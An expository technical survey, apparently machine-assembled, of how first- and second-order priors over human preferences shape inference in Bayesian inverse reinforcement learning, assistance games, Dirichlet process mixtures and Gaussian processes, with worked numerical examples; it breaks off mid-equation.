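# Second-order priors over what humans want: how they shape preference inference and deference in assistance games and reward learning

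## What a prior over preferences is, and when a second level matters

A prior over preferences is a probability distribution over what a person might want, set before observing that person. AI researchers build such priors into systems that act for people whose wishes nobody has fully specified. The person a system serves is its *principal*. A *reward function* represents what the principal wants by assigning each state or action a number for how good it is for them. The system is not given this function, so it starts from the prior and updates its probabilities as it observes what the principal does.

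A single prior over preferences describes one unknown person. A system that serves many people, or one person over many tasks, also has to represent how preferences vary from case to case. It can treat that variation as unknown too and put a distribution over it, called a *second-order prior* or, in statistics, a hyperprior. This second distribution makes no difference to many decisions, but it determines what the system does in some.

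### Learning from one principal's choices

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind a given behaviour. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

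Behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2007 paper that founded the approach, Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an expert's chosen action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. The expert might be trying to reach any of the three, so they keep all the candidate reward functions and give each one a probability.

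To do this they need a model of how a principal with reward function $R$ chooses. Write $Q^*(s,a;R)$ for the total discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. A *Boltzmann-rational* principal takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}},$$

so that mistakes occur but costly ones are rare. The number β sets how rare. At β = 0 the principal picks at random and an observer learns nothing. As β grows the principal sticks ever more closely to the best actions. Given a set $D$ of observed choices, Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior $P(R)$:

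$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R).$$

That is Bayesian IRL. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same update and still describes the Boltzmann rule as the standard one.

A small example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose there are two *types* of principal, groups whose members share one reward function. Type A values a short report one unit more than a long one, type B the reverse, and β = 2. A type A principal then asks for the short report with probability 0.88, and one such request multiplies the odds on type A by $e^2$, about 7.4. This raises a prior of 0.5 on type A to 0.88, but a prior of 0.1 only to 0.45. A second request for a short report raises the latter to 0.86.

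For the prior $P(R)$, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution for someone with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution when most states probably have little reward, and a distribution with peaks at both extremes for planning problems with a few goal states. For adventure games, they use a prior that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure. They also show that a method with no explicit prior can have an implicit one. They prove that an earlier IRL algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which has no explicit prior, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

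They also prove that if a system must commit to a policy with no chance of learning more, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the *mean* reward function under its posterior. This is because, for a fixed policy, value is linear in the rewards, so the expected value equals the value at the expected rewards. The posterior's spread around its mean makes no difference to such a system, but it starts to matter once the system can ask or wait.

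### Assistance games

In Bayesian IRL the machine only observes the person, whereas *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) also has it help. In the paper's *hidden-goal* Markov decision process, each episode begins with a goal drawn at random from a distribution $I_G$. The person knows the goal, but the assistant sees the person's actions and must help without being told the goal. Twelve graduate students tested the assistant in a grid world, where it opened doors for them and saved them a little over half of their actions. The researchers estimated that opening doors at random would have saved a quarter, and that an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

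Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the person from a part of the environment into a second player. Their game, known as CIRL or as an *assistance game*, is a tuple

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\{\mathcal A^H,\mathcal A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal A^H$ and $\mathcal A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on a parameter θ from the set Θ. Both players receive this reward, but only the human observes θ. Both players know the distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$, which generates the starting state and θ together and so contains the prior over preferences.

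Fern and colleagues' model is roughly the special case in which θ specifies a goal state. Making the human a player adds an incentive to teach, because the human may accept a little less reward now to leave the robot better informed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that an optimal pair of policies needs no information about the history beyond the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

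Their office-supplies example shows how the prior affects the robot's choice. The human makes two items, and then the robot, acting alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Paperclips are worth θ apiece and staples 1 − θ. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot starts from a uniform prior and sees two staples, its mean for θ is 1/6, so it makes 90 staples, worth 75 in expectation against 50 for the mixture. If it sees one of each, its mean is 1/2, so it makes the mixture, worth 50 against 45 for 90 of either kind. With a different prior, whose mean within the middle range is 0.4, seeing one of each would instead lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 54 in expectation.

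The prior can even lead the robot to do the same thing whatever the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building game in which the human wants either an L or one other four-block shape. With two blocks standing, the human can put the third at the side, which suits both shapes, or on top, which suits only the L. A robot that models the human as perfectly rational and working alone expects a human who wants the other shape to always choose the side, and one who wants the L to choose it half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the other shape is $b$, a side move raises that probability to $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below 1/3, the updated probability is still under one half, so the robot completes the L whichever move the human makes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the problem by having the robot assume that the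 human picks moves with the robot's inference in mind.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) do without $P_0$ in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They let θ change every round, in a sequence fixed before play begins, and compare the reward human and assistant earn with that of the best pair of policies in hindsight. Over many rounds, their algorithms guarantee about 1 − 1/e (63%) of that best pair's reward. They prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. In the 2016 definition, $P_0$ is part of the game. Both players take it as given, and the robot has no way to revise it after serving somebody else.

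### Three levels

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, supply the missing layer. Their model is a chain:

$$\eta\;\longrightarrow\;\phi\;\longrightarrow\;(\rho_m,\pi_m)\;\longrightarrow\;d_m$$

The modeller chooses η, the second-order prior. Each draw from η is a whole population distribution φ, and each draw from φ gives the reward function $\rho_m$ and policy $\pi_m$ of principal $m$. The learner sees only $d_m$, the behaviour that principal displays. The index $m$ can run over different people doing one task or over one person doing different tasks.

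Any single φ, used as the starting belief about one principal who is still unobserved, is a *first-order prior*. Averaging all the candidate φ's, each weighted by its probability under η, also gives a distribution over one principal's reward function. That average is the *marginal prior*:

$$\bar p(\theta)=\int \phi(\theta)\,d\eta(\phi).$$

In one simulation, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the parameters of a population at random, drew a reward function for each task from that population, and had a simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrator take 50 steps per task. A learner with all three levels lost less reward than a flat learner, which assumed the same reward function for every demonstration. As tasks accumulated, the three-level learner improved and the flat one slowly got worse. The data came from the kind of hierarchy that the three-level learner assumes, so the result shows the gain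 when that assumption holds.

The upper levels can be used in two ways. Hierarchical Bayes keeps a full posterior over φ, while empirical Bayes picks one φ, for instance the one that best fits past data, and then treats it as known. Much applied work does something like empirical Bayes when a new user arrives. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes the conventional practice in models of consumer choice, which is to fit a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal N(\mu^{\text{pop}},\Sigma^{\text{pop}})$ to the preference weights of earlier users and use it as the prior for the next user. The mean is the centre of the population, and the covariance describes how much its members differ. Until the new user makes a first choice, the posterior equals this prior, so recommendations made before then depend entirely on how good the fit is. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences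 Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) does much the same for a chatbot's answering style. It learns a mixture of preference profiles from completed sessions and uses that mixture as the prior for each new user.

### Where the second level drops out

Take one principal with reward parameter θ and observed behaviour $D$. Bayes' rule over all three levels gives

$$P(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid\theta)\int\phi(\theta)\,d\eta(\phi)\;=\;P(D\mid\theta)\,\bar p(\theta).$$

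The population distribution drops out, leaving only the marginal prior. This holds for any number of observations, provided that θ does not change and the population affects the principal's behaviour only through θ. Two systems with very different second-order priors but the same marginal will therefore draw the same inferences about a lone principal and make the same decisions.

Two short papers from 1987, online since 2013, make the general point. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, starts from the requirement that a first-order probability equal the average of the candidate probabilities, weighted by second-order belief. An agent who violated this requirement would be open to a set of bets that lose for certain. Calculating expected utility from the average gives every act the same score as calculating it from both levels. Kyburg concluded that second-order probabilities have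 "nothing to contribute conceptually" and that one joint distribution can serve the same purpose. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, likewise observes that people's bets on a single event cannot show whether they believe in a two-stage lottery or the equivalent one-stage lottery.

This result applies to agents who maximise expected utility, but people's decisions also depend on how confident they are in their own probabilities, as *Subjective and Objective Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* remarks in passing.

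Kyburg himself points out a gap in his argument. Many joint distributions share the same marginals, so looking only at marginals can lose information. Pearl illustrates this with two coins. One is ordinary. The other comes from a crooked gambler's basement and has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of having a 0.6 probability of heads, and a 10% chance of having a 0.4 probability of heads. For the next toss, both coins have a 0.5 probability of heads. After ten heads in a row, that probability is still 0.5 for the ordinary coin but 0.54 for the gambler's coin. Pearl explains that being unsure of a probability means being ready to change it, and a model that lists the ways the coin might be loaded already includes that readiness. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) sums up the position: higher-order probabilities exist, but they follow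 entirely from the original model.

A second-order prior over preferences therefore matters for the joint distribution over many principals. When the system is unsure about the population, what it learns about one principal is evidence about the next. This no longer holds if the system is certain about the population, because it then treats each principal as an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

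### Nine principals

Two systems will serve a series of principals, each of type A or type B. The first system is certain that the population splits evenly between the types. The second system does not know the split and puts a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the share $q$ of type A. Both systems give the first principal a 0.5 probability of being type A, since the second system's prior on $q$ has a mean of 0.5.

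Now let the first eight principals all turn out to be type A. The first system still gives a probability of 0.5 that the ninth is type A, because under its prior the run can only be luck. The second multiplies its uniform prior by $q^8$, the chance of eight A's in a row when the share is $q$. The resulting posterior density is $9q^8$, and its mean, 9/10, is the second system's probability that the ninth is type A. In general, after $k$ A's among $n$ principals, the second system gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for the next one, a formula that goes back to Laplace. Before seeing any principals, the first system gave a run of eight A's a probability of 1/256, and the second gave it 1/9.

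Other second-order priors with the same marginal lie between and beyond these two. With a beta distribution whose parameters both equal $k$, the system behaves as if it had already observed $k$ principals of each type.

| Second-order prior on the share of type A | First principal is A | Ninth is A, after eight A's |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the share is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Beta, $k=100$ | 0.5 | 0.52 |
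| Beta, $k=10$ | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Uniform ($k=1$) | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Beta, $k=0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Certain that all principals share one type, A or B | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows the assumption behind Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's flat learner. The top row describes a system that learns nothing from one person about another. The middle column does not distinguish these two cases.

In practice a system sees choices and has to infer types from them. Suppose each of the eight principals made one request, all for the short report, with β = 2 as before. The second system's probability that the ninth principal prefers short reports is then 0.88 instead of 0.90, so the noise makes little difference. If the ninth principal then asks for a long report, the first system's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.12, and it in all likelihood serves this person correctly. The second system's drops only from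 0.88 to 0.51, because the other eight principals' requests offset the ninth's own. Had the ninth asked for a short report, the second system would have been at 0.98 and the first at 0.88. Using other principals' requests therefore helps the system serve typical principals but delays its recognition of unusual ones.

The change can reverse a decision. Suppose an irreversible action is worth 1 to a type A principal and −2 to a type B. Before the ninth principal makes any request, the first system calculates an expected value of −0.5 and would hold back. The second system, having identified the first eight principals as type A, calculates 0.7 and would act. The same shift changes the expected gain from letting the principal decide, which is the quantity analyzed in the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which the robot can act at once or leave the human free to switch it off.

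Whether 0.9 is a good estimate depends on whether the ninth principal comes from the same population as the other eight, as the calculation assumes. *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (2025) states the usual version of this assumption explicitly, with a prior over population models and users who are independent given the model. Arcanjo and colleagues add the practical conditions that earlier users must have done a comparable task, with compatible attributes and the same form of utility model. The eight A's are poor evidence about a ninth principal from another country, or about the same eight people in a different job.

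Evidence can also carry over between tasks for a single person. Fern and colleagues' assistant records which goal the person reached in each episode and estimates $I_G$ from the counts, usually with a Laplace correction. The common form of this correction adds one to every count, which generalises the nine-principals arithmetic to any number of goals. Fern and colleagues left learning the goal distribution from a population of users to future work.

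### Which priors are second-order

Whether a prior is second-order depends on what a draw from it represents. A draw from a Dirichlet process is itself a probability distribution, so if that distribution describes a population of principals, the Dirichlet process is a second-order prior in the full sense. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also use a Dirichlet distribution, the finite counterpart, one level down, where a draw is one principal's reward function. This works because they treat a reward function as a fixed total of reward divided among the states, which has the same mathematical form as a probability distribution. A mixture of known types in known proportions is a first-order prior, and it gains a second level when the proportions or the types are uncertain.

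A Gaussian process with a fixed mean and *kernel* is a first-order prior, however flexible its functions may be. Each draw is a function, such as one principal's reward for every possible situation, and the kernel sets how similar the rewards of two situations are. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes the ordinary Bayesian IRL prior as a random process that gives a joint distribution over the rewards of any set of state-action pairs. In the assistance game of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the human's utility comes from a Gaussian process whose mean and kernel are common knowledge. If each new human were an independent draw from that process, a robot that had served eight people would know no more about the ninth than it had known about the first at the start. If the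 mean or the kernel's settings were instead uncertain but shared by everyone, the robot could use what it learned from the eight to predict the ninth's preferences.

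## Dirichlet processes and finite mixtures: mathematical analysis of priors that sort people into types

In the nine-principals example the system knew the two types and was unsure only how common each was. A *finite mixture* extends that model to K types. Type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the population, and its members' reward functions follow a distribution $f(\theta\mid\mu_k)$ centred on $\mu_k$. The population distribution is

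$$\phi(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f(\theta\mid\mu_k).$$

Work on IRL usually makes $f$ a point mass, so every member of type $k$ has exactly the reward function $\mu_k$. When the shares are unknown, their usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of $K$ shares that sum to one. Each type's reward function is an independent draw from a common *base distribution* $G_0$.

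### Fixing the number of types

The modeller still has to supply K. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes an early method that Babeş and colleagues published in 2011 for fitting such a model. The method starts with K guessed reward functions and alternates between two steps. It calculates the probability that each type produced each observed trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), then refits each type's reward function by gradient ascent, weighting each trajectory by that probability. Newer models often keep the fixed K. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets a person change reward functions mid-trajectory, but only within a set of K.

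When K is too small, a fitted type can blend several real ones. Suppose half of a population prefers short reports and the other half prefers long ones, equally strongly. With K = 1, the best-fitting reward function values short and long reports equally, even though nobody in the population does.

A newcomer who fits none of the K types causes a different problem. Suppose a system has correctly learned types A and B, and K = 2 rules out any others. It then meets an indifferent principal, who is equally likely to ask for a short or a long report each time. Requests for short and long reports cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. After 100 requests, there is a 76% chance that one count leads by four or more. With β = 2 as before, the system then gives a probability of at least 0.9997 to type A or to type B, and chance determines which. It can never infer that the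 principal is indifferent, because that type has a prior probability of zero.

Setting K too high does less harm, because the extra types can stay nearly empty. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, recalls Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem that the extra types lose almost all their weight as data accumulate if the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution on the shares are small enough.

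### The Dirichlet process

The alternative is to let K go to infinity. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) starts from K types whose shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to α/K. As K grows, the parameters still add up to α, and in the limit the population distribution $G$ follows a *Dirichlet process*, written $G\sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha,G_0)$. According to Teh's lecture slides *Bayesian Nonparametrics*, statisticians have rediscovered the Dirichlet process many times by taking this limit.

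The formal definition does not mention types. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives it as follows. Cut the space of reward functions into any finite number of regions $A_1,\dots,A_M$. Then $G$ follows $\mathrm{DP}(\alpha,G_0)$ if the shares of the population in those regions always satisfy

$$(G(A_1),\dots,G(A_M))\sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0(A_1),\dots,\alpha G_0(A_M)).$$

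The share of principals whose reward functions lie in a region $A$ has mean $G_0(A)$ and variance $G_0(A)\{1-G_0(A)\}/(\alpha+1)$. So $G_0$ is the modeller's best guess at the population, and the concentration parameter α sets how closely the modeller expects the real population to resemble it. If $G_0$ puts half its probability on reward functions that favour short reports, the share of principals who favour them has a mean of 0.5 for any α. Its standard deviation is 0.35 when α = 1 and 0.20 when α = 5.

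The beta distributions in the nine-principals table are a special case. If $G_0$ contains only types A and B, each with probability one half, the share of type A has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α/2. The uniform prior in that table corresponds to α = 2, and the row with $k=10$ to α = 20.

Another construction, *stick-breaking*, produces the types one by one. It starts with a stick of length one and breaks off a random fraction drawn from a Beta(1, α) distribution. The length of that piece is the first type's share of the population, and the type's reward function is drawn from $G_0$. The process then repeats on the remaining stick indefinitely, with new draws each time. Each break removes an average of 1/(1+α) of the remaining stick, so after five types the unassigned share of the population averages 3% when α = 1 and 40% when α = 5.

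### The rule for the next principal

Suppose the system knows the types of the first $n$ principals, and $n_k$ of them belong to type $k$. Averaging over everything it does not know about $G$ gives a simple rule for principal $n+1$:

$$P(\text{existing type }k)=\frac{n_k}{\alpha+n},\qquad P(\text{new type})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}.$$

A new type's reward function is a fresh draw from $G_0$. Statisticians call this rule the *Chinese restaurant process*, after a story in which each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number seated there, and sometimes starts a new one. Linero describes α as a prior number of observations, because $G_0$ has the same weight in the rule as α principals would.

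The expected number of types among $n$ principals is the sum of each principal's chance of belonging to a new type, $\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\alpha/(\alpha+i)$. For 20 principals and α = 1, the expected number is 3.6, and the next principal has a 1/21 chance, or 4.8%, of belonging to a new type. With α = 5, the expected number rises to 8.5 and the chance to 5/25, or 20%.

| α | Two principals share a type | Expected types among 20 | 21st principal is of a new type | Expected types among 1,000 |
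|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.6 | 4.8% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 17% | 8.5 | 20% | 27 |
| 100 | 1% | 18.3 | 83% | 240 |

The number of types grows with the logarithm of the number of principals, so new types keep appearing, but less and less often. As α approaches zero, everyone shares one reward function, as in the bottom row of the nine-principals table. As α grows without bound, $G$ approaches $G_0$, as in the top row. The marginal prior is $G_0$ for every α, so α does not affect how the system treats its first principal.

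### How behaviour opens a new type

Once the newcomer acts, the system updates the seating rule's probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of the indifferent principal, suppose the system has already served ten principals of type A and ten of type B, with α = 1. The prior probability that the newcomer belongs to a new type is then 4.8%. Let $G_0$ make a new type's probability of requesting a short report uniform between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 in the difference in value between the two reports.

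If the newcomer makes five short requests and five long ones, the probability of a new type rises from 4.8% to 59%. After ten of each, it is 99%. With eight short requests and two long ones, it would be 4%, and nearly all the remaining probability would be on type A.

These figures depend on the width of $G_0$ as well as on α. If $G_0$ is instead a wider Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10, five requests of each kind raise the probability of a new type only to 11%, and ten of each raise it to 87%. Most draws from the wider distribution are reward functions with a very strong preference one way or the other, which make equal numbers of the two requests extremely unlikely. A modeller who widens $G_0$ to avoid excluding any reward function therefore also makes new types harder to establish.

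### The sampler

The system has to jointly infer the types, their reward functions and which type each person belongs to from trajectories alone. Even 20 trajectories can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways, so Choi and Kim sample from the posterior with a Markov chain that moves between groupings.

1. Start from any grouping, with a reward function for each type.
2. Take one trajectory and draw a candidate type for it from the seating rule, counting only the other trajectories. If the candidate is a new type, draw its reward function from $G_0$.
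3. Compare the likelihood of the trajectory under the candidate's reward function with its likelihood under the present one. If the candidate fits at least as well, move the trajectory. If it fits worse, move it with probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
4. After doing this for every trajectory, propose a small change to each type's reward function, and accept or reject the change by a similar test.
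5. Go back to step 2, and repeat many times.

For step 4, write $h(r)$ for the prior density of a reward function $r$ times the likelihood of all the trajectories now in that type. The proposal is

$$r^*=r+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla\log h(r)+\tau\varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and τ sets the size of the step. The gradient pushes the proposal towards reward functions that explain the type's members better, and the noise keeps the chain exploring.

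Step 3 can be slow because it proposes a new type's reward function without using the requests. Suppose the indifferent principal's ten requests are currently assigned to type A. A new type that values both reports equally makes those requests about 77 times more probable, so the chain accepts it at once. A new type that values short reports two units more than type A does makes them about 7,400 times less probable, so the chain almost always rejects it. Good proposals are rare when the reward function has dozens of features.

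In some models the reward functions can be integrated out, leaving only the grouping to sample. This requires a prior and a likelihood whose product has a convenient form. No prior gives such a product with the Boltzmann likelihood, because evaluating that likelihood means solving a planning problem. Neal's *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (2000) gives samplers for such cases, and IRL researchers have adapted them. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) assign each trajectory in a single step, choosing among the existing types and one fresh draw from $G_0$. An existing type is weighted by $n_k$ times the trajectory's likelihood under that type, and the fresh draw by α times the likelihood under that draw. Computing each likelihood takes 100 rounds of value iteration,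 so the amount of computation grows with both the number of trajectories and the number of types. In small simulated worlds, both this sampler and Choi and Kim's came close to the true number of types.

When a new trajectory arrives after the chain has finished, Choi and Kim do not run the chain again. They average the reward functions already found, weighting each by its type's size and by how well it explains the new trajectory. To allow for a new type, they add the single reward function that best fits the new trajectory under the prior, with weight α. This shortcut overestimates the probability of a new type, because a best fit is always at least as good as the average over $G_0$. For the principal with five requests of each kind, it gives a new type 79% whether $G_0$ is the original or the wide one, while the exact answers are 59% and 11%.

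These samplers sort trajectories, and one person may produce several. Choi and Kim assume no information about who produced which trajectory, so someone whose aims change from day to day can appear under several types. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) wrote *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* with such people in mind. They saw workers on a farm's processing line switch between picking up a few onions to inspect and rolling many over for a quicker, less accurate look. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide even a single demonstration into pieces, each with its own simple subgoal. To sort people, a modeller has to reassign all of a person's trajectories as one block.

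### What the prior assumes about people

A draw from a Dirichlet process is a discrete distribution, even if the base distribution $G_0$ is smooth. Members of a type therefore have exactly the same reward function, and two people who differ slightly belong to different types. The seating rule also ignores how close values are to each other. Suppose twenty principals have weights close to 0.7 on brevity, no two of them equal. The next principal either takes one of those exact values or gets a new one drawn from $G_0$, and the twenty observations do not make an unobserved value such as 0.72 any more likely in that draw. A mixture that allows some spread within each type can account for closeness, but the modeller must then choose or learn the spread.

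Linero shows how badly exact sharing can fit a population in which everyone differs. In this analysis the system observes each individual value precisely and also learns α from the data. Under a Dirichlet process, the absence of ties is evidence for a large α, and a large α pulls the estimated population towards $G_0$. The outcome depends on the prior for α:

- With an exponential prior whose mean is 1, the estimate settles on a blend of about 68% true population and 32% $G_0$, however many people the system observes.
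- With a half-Cauchy prior, which allows very large values, it settles on $G_0$ itself, as if the system had observed nobody.
- With a half-normal prior, which makes very large values much less likely, it reaches the truth.

All of these priors give some probability to populations arbitrarily close to the true one, so their wide support did not guarantee learning. The failure does not occur in the usual mixture models, in which the system sees only noisy data about each value, such as behaviour.

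Reward functions outside the support of $G_0$ never appear, because every type is drawn from $G_0$. Choi and Kim write the reward as a weighted sum of listed features and put a Gaussian on the weights. This prior allows any combination of weights on those features, but it excludes a principal who cares about an unlisted feature. If a modeller allowed only positive weights, the prior would also exclude anyone who dislikes a listed feature. Raising α does not bring in the excluded reward functions, because it only makes the system draw from the same $G_0$ more often.

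The seating rule also favours types that are already large. If 20 principals fall into types of 12, 5 and 3, then with α = 1 the next one has a 57% chance of joining the largest type, 24% and 14% chances of joining the other two, and a 4.8% chance of starting a new type. As in the nine-principals example, this helps typical newcomers at the expense of unusual ones. If a newcomer belongs to the smallest type, the prior odds are four to one in favour of the largest type instead, though one request that favours the smallest type by a factor of 7.4 is enough to make it the more likely of the two.

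The same tendency makes uneven groupings more likely. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, point out that, for a given number of types, the probability of a set of sizes is inversely proportional to the product of the sizes. If 20 principals fall into exactly two types, the prior gives 30% to a split of 19 and 1 and only 3% to a split of 10 and 10, whatever the value of α.

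### Counting the types

A Dirichlet process does not need K in advance, but Miller and Harrison proved that the number of groups it infers is not a reliable estimate of K when α is fixed. Their paper *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013) shows this in a simple case, where the data come from a single Gaussian group and the model is given the group's exact shape. As the amount of data grows, the posterior probability that there is one group goes to zero.

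The reason is that the prior gives substantial probability to groups of one. With α = 1, the probability that all $n$ principals share a type is $1/n$, and the probability that one of them is alone and the rest are together is $1/(n-1)$. For 20 principals these are 5.0% and 5.3%, and for a million they are still almost equal. Splitting one person off lowers the likelihood, because that person's behaviour then has to come from a fresh draw from $G_0$. But this reduction does not grow with $n$, since it involves only one person, so the posterior keeps giving weight to an extra type however large $n$ gets.

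Under their general theorem, the posterior probability of the true number of clusters does not converge to one. The theorem covers most standard continuous models, and also discrete data if some outcome is possible under every parameter value. Boltzmann-rational choices from a finite menu meet this condition because every option has positive probability under every reward function. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the theorem to other priors over groupings.

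Miller and Harrison attribute the problem to misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures rather than a defect in them, and Ascolani's results support that view. When the data come from K types and α is large enough, the number of types in the posterior grows like α times the logarithm of $n$. But the share of people outside K main types shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, and each main type converges to a true one. The proof assumes measurements with smooth noise, such as Gaussian, and does not cover choices from a menu. If choices behave similarly, the extra types would hardly affect what a system does for a newcomer, but they would mislead a designer who reported the number of types in the posterior as the number of kinds of people.

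There are two standard remedies for someone who wants to recover the number of types. One is to put a prior on α and learn it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that this can recover the true number, with α shrinking towards zero. Their main theorem assumes that no observation could have come from more than one type. Boltzmann-rational principals never satisfy this assumption, because a member of any type can make any choice.

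The other remedy is to return to a finite mixture and put a prior on the number of types, K. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) restates Nobile's 1994 result that this recovers the true K if the model of each type is exactly right and the mixture is identifiable. But *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) shows that if the assumed shape of a type is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite K goes to zero as data accumulate, because the model keeps adding types to correct the shape. If the prior has an upper limit on K, the posterior typically concentrates at that limit.

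A model that assumes everyone of a type has the same reward function is likely to make this error when people broadly agree but their reward functions aren't identical, at least when the system sees enough of each person to tell them apart. The number of types it infers would then depend largely on how much data it had.

### A Dirichlet prior over states

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's Dirichlet prior on a single principal's reward function has nothing to do with types of people. For $S$ states it is

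$$\rho(s)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_s\rho(s)=1,\qquad \rho\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(a_1,\dots,a_S).$$

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had previously given each state's reward its own beta distribution, which did not fix the total. In the Boltzmann rule, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the rewards are larger or the principal is more accurate. Fixing the total at one separates the reward function from the principal's accuracy, because only β can then change the scale.

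The prior excludes negative rewards. This makes no difference in a task that never ends, because adding the same amount to every state's reward raises the value of all policies equally. It matters when the principal can finish the task, because a person who dislikes every minute of a chore wants to be done with it, and a reward function without negative values cannot represent that dislike as a penalty for each step.

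This prior does not sort principals into types, because two independent draws from a Dirichlet distribution over states are never equal, whereas two draws from the same $G$ often are. In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simulated hierarchy, the parameters $a_1,\dots,a_S$ come from a gamma distribution and all tasks share them, so the knowledge that carries over between tasks is which states tend to have high rewards.

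The fixed total also means that more reward in one state leaves less for the others. With ten states and equal parameters, the correlation between any two rewards is −0.11, and no choice of parameters makes it positive. The prior therefore cannot represent a belief that neighbouring states are worth about the same.

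## Gaussian processes: mathematical analysis of priors on the shape of a reward function

A principal who likes five-page reports will probably like six-page ones nearly as much. Unlike the Dirichlet priors, a *Gaussian process* over reward functions builds in that expectation. It is a distribution over functions in which the rewards $r(x_1),\dots,r(x_n)$ of any finite list of situations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the process. The mean $m(x)$ is the expected reward of situation $x$ before any observation, and modellers usually set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the rewards of $x$ and $x'$.

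A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_k^2\exp\Big(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{2\ell_i^2}\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of the situation, $\sigma_k^2$ is the prior variance of each reward, and $\ell_i$ is the length-scale of feature $i$. A very long length-scale makes a feature irrelevant, because changing the feature then hardly changes the reward.

### How far one observation reaches

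Suppose the system observes rewards $y$ at situations $X$, each with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The posterior is again a Gaussian process. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give its mean and variance at a new situation $x^*$, for a prior mean of zero:

$$\mu(x^*)=k(x^*,X)\,[K+\sigma^2I]^{-1}y,$$

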